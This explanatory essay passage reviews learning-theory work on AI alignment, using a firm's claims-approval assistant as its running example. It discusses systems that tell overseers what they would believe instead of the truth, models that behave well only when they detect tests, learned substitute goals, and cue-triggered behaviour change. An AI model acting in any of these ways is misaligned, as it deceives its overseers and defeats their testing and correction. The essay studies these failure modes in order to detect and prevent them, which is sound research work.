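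In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to using such findings to explain why large networks often predict new cases well despite fitting their training data perfectly. A popular explanation is that training finds the simplest model that fits, and that simple models predict well. They argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model with its accuracy on new cases, since the classical theorems are about simple classes of rules. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes an unargued assumption look like an established principle.

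Musat also derives error bounds from the size of the weights, but these bounds don't supply the missing theorem. Like the guarantee for short codes, they give no reason to expect the manager's rule to have a short description. The objection therefore stands, though it concerns the explanation and not the evidence that networks prefer simple functions.

"Receipt" and "stamp" are equally simple as written rules, but a network that reads scanned claims would probably rely on the stamp, because a red stamp is easier to recognise than hundreds of styles of receipt. Langosco and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent will tend to learn a substitute goal if the substitute involves simpler features than the intended goal or offers more frequent rewards.

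### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

Sometimes the rule that competes with the intended one is about the people who supply the labels. Suppose the firm also wants the assistant to report whether each purchase took place. The assistant can see card payments and delivery records, but the manager, whose answers serve as the labels, sees only the claim and its receipt. The assistant might learn to report whether the purchase took place, or it might learn to report what the manager would conclude.

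The two rules agree on every claim that she judges correctly and differ when a forged receipt fools her. If the file includes such a claim, her label is wrong and the truthful rule scores worse than the other. Even the most careful labelling can only make their scores equal.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and named it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The system may have information that the diamond is gone, and the problem is to train it to report this even when the people watching would think the diamond was safe.

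A preference for simplicity might favour the truthful rule. If the system has already worked out where the diamond is, it only has to report that fact. To report what people would believe, it also needs a model of what they can see and how they reason.

The system's internal calculations may not contain anything that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is in the vault". Translating them into human terms could take a long program, and the program might get longer as the system became more sophisticated. A model of human judgement needn't grow in the same way, and a system that is good at predicting people may already have one. Suppose the translation takes 50,000 bits and a model of the manager takes 200,000. The truthful rule is shorter if the assistant has to build everything from scratch. If the assistant already has a model of her and needs only 1,000 bits to use it, the rule that relies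 on that model is shorter. A stronger preference for simplicity would then favour that rule over the truthful one even more.

There is also an argument that no training method could guarantee truthful answers in general. Suppose a method starts from correct answers to easy questions and produces a system that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and always correctly answers "yes" in at least one new case. We could add that case to the examples and run the method again, repeating this until we had eventually answered every question, however strange.

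One strange question is whether a dog would be healthy after an operation that turned its whole body into its mirror image. Its organs would work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, the system would need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, which a few easy questions about health don't seem to reveal.

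This is a reason for doubt but not a proof of impossibility, because a useful system could answer only questions with a clear meaning and decline the rest. The process would then stop before it reached the dog. The supposed guarantees also assume a great deal because, as with the checklists, information that isn't in the examples has to come from the class of rules or some other assumption. A method that met both conditions would need that information built in.

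### Towards a learning theory of alignment

Two papers from 2026 adapt PAC learning to objectives that only partly express what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a car that learns by imitating human drivers. The car can improve its average score by predicting more accurately where people drive on a wide road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards.

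Their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, replaces the single objective with many separate requirements. Each has a way to score errors, a distribution of situations and a limit on the average error. The learner trains on some of these requirements, and the aim is to break as few as possible of all the requirements it might face. The learner gets no credit for doing better than a limit, so very smooth driving can't compensate for collisions. The finance manager could set one limit for ordinary claims, another for late claims from employees in hospital and a third for foreign purchases.

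Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the requirements as random draws from a larger population. They define the *misalignment gap* as the difference between a model's average penalty on the whole population and its average penalty on the requirements it trained on. The penalty is the square of the amount by which the model exceeds a limit. Their simplest method estimates the gap to within ε, with a risk of failure δ, using 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements with 1/ε examples of each, plus the same total number of examples from the training requirements. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples in total.

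This guarantee holds for any model, however complicated, but squaring the excess weakens it. A model that met every training requirement and exceeded every other limit by 30 percentage points would have a gap of only about 0.09, so the estimate might not detect it. To detect an excess of 10 points on every requirement, the firm would need an ε below 0.01, and therefore more than 350,000 new requirements. A refined version of the method needs fewer examples when ε is small, but the firm would still have to find the requirements.

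It is harder to make the population of requirements represent what the manager wants. If nobody thinks of a claim with a receipt and no stamp, the assistant could meet every requirement and still follow the stamp. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that it is still an open challenge to choose faithful requirements and to work out when success on some requirements will extend to others.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask the narrower question of how a learner can choose an acceptable reply from several drawn from an existing model, without retraining it. They assume that the model produces an acceptable reply to any request with a probability of at least γ, and that the learner has seen example replies labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. If γ is 20%, 24 replies will include an acceptable one at least 99% of the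 time, but the learner must still learn how to identify it.

They prove that this is possible exactly when the class of standards has a finite *alignment dimension*. A class can separate a pair of replies to a request both ways if one of its standards accepts only the first reply and another accepts only the second. The alignment dimension is the largest number of such pairs for which the class contains a standard for every combination of choices. It plays the same role as the VC dimension but counts only differences that affect which reply to choose.

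Suppose the manager accepts any reply up to some maximum length. No such standard accepts a longer reply while rejecting a shorter one, so the alignment dimension is zero. The assistant can always choose the shortest reply without seeing any examples or learning her limit. If the class contains every possible standard and there are infinitely many possible requests, the dimension is infinite and no number of examples is enough.

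The earlier result on learning from correct demonstrations needed a finite number of possible standards. The theorem extends it to infinite classes, but needs labels on several replies to each request. It also assumes that the manager's true standard is in the class and that her labels are correct, so it wouldn't help if a forged receipt had fooled her. The guarantee only covers test requests from the same distribution as the training requests, so it would lapse if the post room closed and the requests changed.

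## Testing whether a trained model has learned the intended rule

The firm can test its trained assistant on new claims and compare each decision with the manager's. A mistake shows that the assistant hasn't learned her rule exactly. If the assistant makes no mistakes, the right conclusion is less clear.

### What a clean test establishes

Let p be the probability that the assistant decides a random claim wrongly. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this probability is just under 5%, and it is even lower for larger p. So 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. More generally, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

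The calculation is the same as for a single bad rule in PAC learning, so it works for any model, however complicated. As before, the 95% describes the testing procedure, not the chance that this particular assistant is reliable. The firm must also choose the final model before testing it. If it tests 20 versions that each get one claim in 1,000 wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 3,000 tests.

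*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this method to software that turns written descriptions into formal engineering models. The software succeeded in all 604 trials, which gives 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.5% of the time on the same mix of cases. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on up to a million versions of school maths problems. For models that made no errors, it gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on the error rate, at a stricter confidence level than 95%.

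A failure rate just below 0.1% still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests can miss failures simply because people often use a model many more times than its developers tested it. The failures may also all be of one kind. The assistant that follows the post room's stamp instead of the receipt is wrong on 0.1% of claims, so it has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

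Developers can usually fix or plan for a failure they have found, so they may worry more about kinds of failure they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session reveals a new kind. The method resembles a series of bets that no new kind will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were, say, 1%. If the chance is 1% or more, a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. A gambler who does so therefore has good evidence that the chance of a new kind has fallen below 1%.

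Unlike an ordinary confidence limit, this one stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. But the method assumes that the test tasks resemble the tasks the model will be used for, or differ from them in a known way, and that someone can recognise a new failure.

### When a model behaves differently in tests

Some models can tell tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that good behaviour in tests may then be compatible with several underlying goals, a problem called *normative indistinguishability*. The theorem makes three assumptions:

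1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only finitely many situations.
2. Some of the possible models respond to signs that a test is under way.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Every test result is then equally probable under both models, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, since the conclusion follows from it whether or not either model can detect a test. The firm had the same problem when ten labelled claims left 64 possible rules.

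If a model can detect tests, random sampling may not reveal its errors in use. A rule that is wrong on 1% of claims in use will normally be wrong on about 1% of random test claims. But a model that behaves differently in tests could get every test claim right, however many there are, so the 3/n limit would apply only to its behaviour in tests.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that the difference in behaviour between tests and use is limited by how much information the model has about whether it is in a test. Suppose half the claims are tests, and nobody who saw only what the assistant sees could tell which ones with more than 51% accuracy. The rate of any behaviour can then differ by at most two percentage points between tests and use. The theorem therefore allows probabilistic assurance, but the tests have to be very realistic. In this example, a failure rate of 0.1% in tests guarantees only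 that the rate in use is at most 2.1%.

The manager can avoid the problem by choosing the tests afterwards. If the assistant decides real claims and she then checks a random sample of its decisions, it has no information about which claims she will choose. The usual limit then applies to its real decisions over that period, though the firm has to accept some risk while it collects the evidence.

### The trilemma of soundness, completeness and tractability

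*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) considers procedures for certifying that an AI system is aligned. A procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it certifies every aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that if alignment means behaving correctly over an unlimited range of inputs, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

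One of the two proofs concerns computing time and shows that checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. The other concerns systems that can run any program. A theorem published by Henry Rice in 1953 implies that no program can decide whether such systems are aligned. Agarwal notes that only the first proof applies to language models with fixed memory limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about universal procedures for verifying alignment.

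The other proof concerns information. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above its threshold. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, meaning its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only for inputs between those two numbers. A procedure that tests no input in that range can't tell them apart. To be sound, it must certify neither, so it isn't complete.

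But the procedure could test the input 0.05, the cutoff in the definition of alignment. This test distinguishes the two systems, and it also settles every other case unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. The procedure could also read the threshold from the system's parameters, but the proof covers only what can be learned from outputs.

The general theorem avoids the first objection by assuming that, for any finite set of tests, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers. This assumption is true if every rule is possible, but not if the only possible rules are checklists.

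Both proofs are also about procedures that work for every system. A developer needs to verify only one system, and can choose a design that is easier to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees, but accepts that proofs like these don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

Agarwal allows for probabilistic assurance, with a small risk of certifying a bad system. Another option is to prove that a system behaves correctly on a limited range of inputs. In one experiment, Agarwal trained a small network to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast, sound method proved that it did so in a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but not in one covering 64%. The proof may have failed because the network, which was only about 95% accurate, broke the rule somewhere in the larger square, rather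 than because the method was weak.

### Arvan's argument from grue and rule-following

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses grue and Kripke's puzzle about rule-following to argue that nobody can reliably align language models. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025, Arvan compares the rule of telling humans the truth with the rule of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lying. All the evidence before that moment fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works as well with a later one.

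Arvan concludes that safety tests can give only an illusion of success. Infinitely many rules match good behaviour so far and depart from it later, so Arvan also holds that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

That last step doesn't follow, because infinitely many possibilities can share a small probability. If the plain rule has a 90% chance of being correct, the dated ones could have chances of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, adding up to 10%. To make the dated rules more probable, Arvan would need something like the equal weighting that made learning impossible in the no-free-lunch theorems. Neural networks strongly favour simple functions rather than weighting all functions equally.

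The rest of the argument is the ordinary problem of induction, and applies equally to bridges, medicines and people. It also applies to Arvan's own proposal to control AI as societies control people, through policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The evidence that deterrence works comes from the past, so it also fits the hypothesis "deterrence works until 2030". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, explains that Goodman was asking which hypotheses scientists may legitimately use for predictions, not arguing that they may use none.

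Arvan's worry is still more serious for language models than for emeralds. Nothing we know about emeralds suggests that a date could change their colour, but training can make a model's behaviour depend on a particular cue, as it did with the poisoned fish recipes. Developers can test a suspected cue by varying it, but Arvan is right that they can't do this with every condition, because nobody can safely test how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity. For such conditions, the 3/n limit gives no assurance, so any confidence has to come from other evidence about the model.

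Kripke's puzzle also suggests a practical difference between people and models. As Barman and colleagues note, an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model's benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements. A firm that keeps checking its assistant's decisions can correct some mistakes that no earlier benchmark could have revealed.

### Predicting an agent's choices after a change

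Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about its choices after a specified change. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to produce the best value of a known outcome, scored from 0 to 1. They also assume that it correctly predicts the results of each choice in the environment where we observed it, and that we have data on those results. But we don't know its *causal model*, which determines what it expects to happen if that environment changes.

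In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to maximise recovery. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The AI is then used for patients who all take a second drug that gives them normal blood pressure. The table shows recovery rates in the original data, then the rates that two possible causal models predict for the new patients.

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
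|---|---|---|
| Original patients with normal blood pressure (40%) | 50% | 100% |
| Other original patients (60%) | 33% | 33% |
| All patients on the second drug, first causal model | 20% | 80% |
| All patients on the second drug, second causal model | 80% | 40% |

Both causal models fit the original data perfectly. An AI with the first would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A.

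The data do limit what the AI could expect. The second drug makes no difference to the 40% who would have had normal blood pressure anyway, and we know their recovery rates. These patients contribute 20 percentage points to the overall recovery rate with A and 40 points with B. The other 60% could all recover or all fail to recover with either treatment. The overall rate is therefore between 20% and 80% with A, and between 40% and 100% with B. In the AI's causal model, B could be anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better, so we can't rule out either choice.

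When the agent has no other information about the individual case, the smallest possible advantage of B over A is

p·g − (1 − p).

Here p is the share of past cases in which the new condition already held, and g is B's advantage over A in those cases. In the example, p = 0.4 and g = 0.5, which gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If 80% of the original patients had had normal blood pressure, the result would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so we could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A. Since g is at most 1, we can rule out a choice this way only if the new condition held in more than half of past cases.

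Bellot and colleagues prove that this limit is exact. Whenever the formula doesn't rule out A, some causal model fits all the data and makes A the better choice. Observing the agent in several environments gives tighter limits. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

The bounds also assume that we know the agent's goal, and we may not if it learned the wrong one in training. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own measure of recovery, which agrees with the real one in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers. B's smallest possible advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, the advantage could be as low as −1, and the data no longer limit what the AI might choose.

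These are worst-case bounds. A real AI's causal model may be more ordinary than the models that reach these bounds, and knowing something about its structure would narrow the range. But unlike the three general arguments, the bounds show how much we can infer from a particular set of observations. They allow confident predictions only when the new conditions were already common in the past.

### Evidence from inside the model

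Developers can also examine how a model produces its outputs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that people struggle to rule out unexpected behaviour if they don't understand models' internal mechanisms. Santos-Grueiro suggests that internal evidence could distinguish between models that give the same outputs in every test. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers try to find *circuits*, groups of components whose interactions explain a behaviour.

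A network's behaviour may have more than one mechanistic explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could match the same network. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of mechanistic interpretability research have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves.

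The firm only needs to know whether the stamp affects the decision, though, so it doesn't need a unique explanation of its whole assistant. Several explanations could imply the same answer. The firm would still have to show that it had correctly identified the part of the network that detects stamps, and that this part has the same function on unfamiliar claims.

If the assistant is an ordinary program, the firm may be able to prove that it never approves a claim without a receipt. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines proof with random testing. If the firm proves that the program is correct on inputs that make up 99% of claims, it needs only 29 random tests without a failure on the remaining 1% to be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 10%, and therefore below 0.1% overall. Without the proof, the same confidence would require about 3,000 tests. But the proof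 can't show that the written definition of a correct decision matches what the manager wants.

A third option is to restrict what the model can learn. A neural network could read each scanned claim and fill in the 20 yes/no answers, and a checklist could then make the decision. If her rule is a checklist, four well-chosen claims would be enough to identify it. The network might still answer "yes" to the receipt question whenever a claim has a stamp, so the firm would have to test the network separately.

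### Signs that a test set does not separate the rules

If the firm suspects a particular wrong rule, it can count the tests on which that rule and the intended one give different answers. The receipt rule and the stamp rule would differ on only about three of 3,000 random claims. If they differ on none of the claims tested, a perfect score doesn't favour either rule. If the model handled about 300 claims on which the rules differ without a failure, the firm could be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such claims is below 1%.

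A feature that is the same in every test is another warning sign. Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that had to cross a grid without touching lava. Every test layout had blue guardrails around a bridge, but only half the layouts after deployment had them. One agent avoided the lava everywhere, while another took a dangerous shortcut when guardrails were scarce. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, and more tests with guardrails would not have revealed the difference between them. After deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

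The firm can also write a deliberately wrong program that checks only the stamp and the budget. If this program passes the test, the assistant's success doesn't show that it reads receipts. Similarly, the firm can hide the receipt on each test claim while leaving the stamp visible. If the assistant's score hardly changes, it can pass the test without using the receipt.

Finally, the firm can train several copies of the assistant with different random seeds and compare their decisions on claims that nobody has labelled. If all the copies pass the test but disagree on these claims, the test has missed a difference between them, and the manager can decide the disputed claims and add them to the test. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the copies may all have learned the same wrong rule, as the CoinRun agents did.
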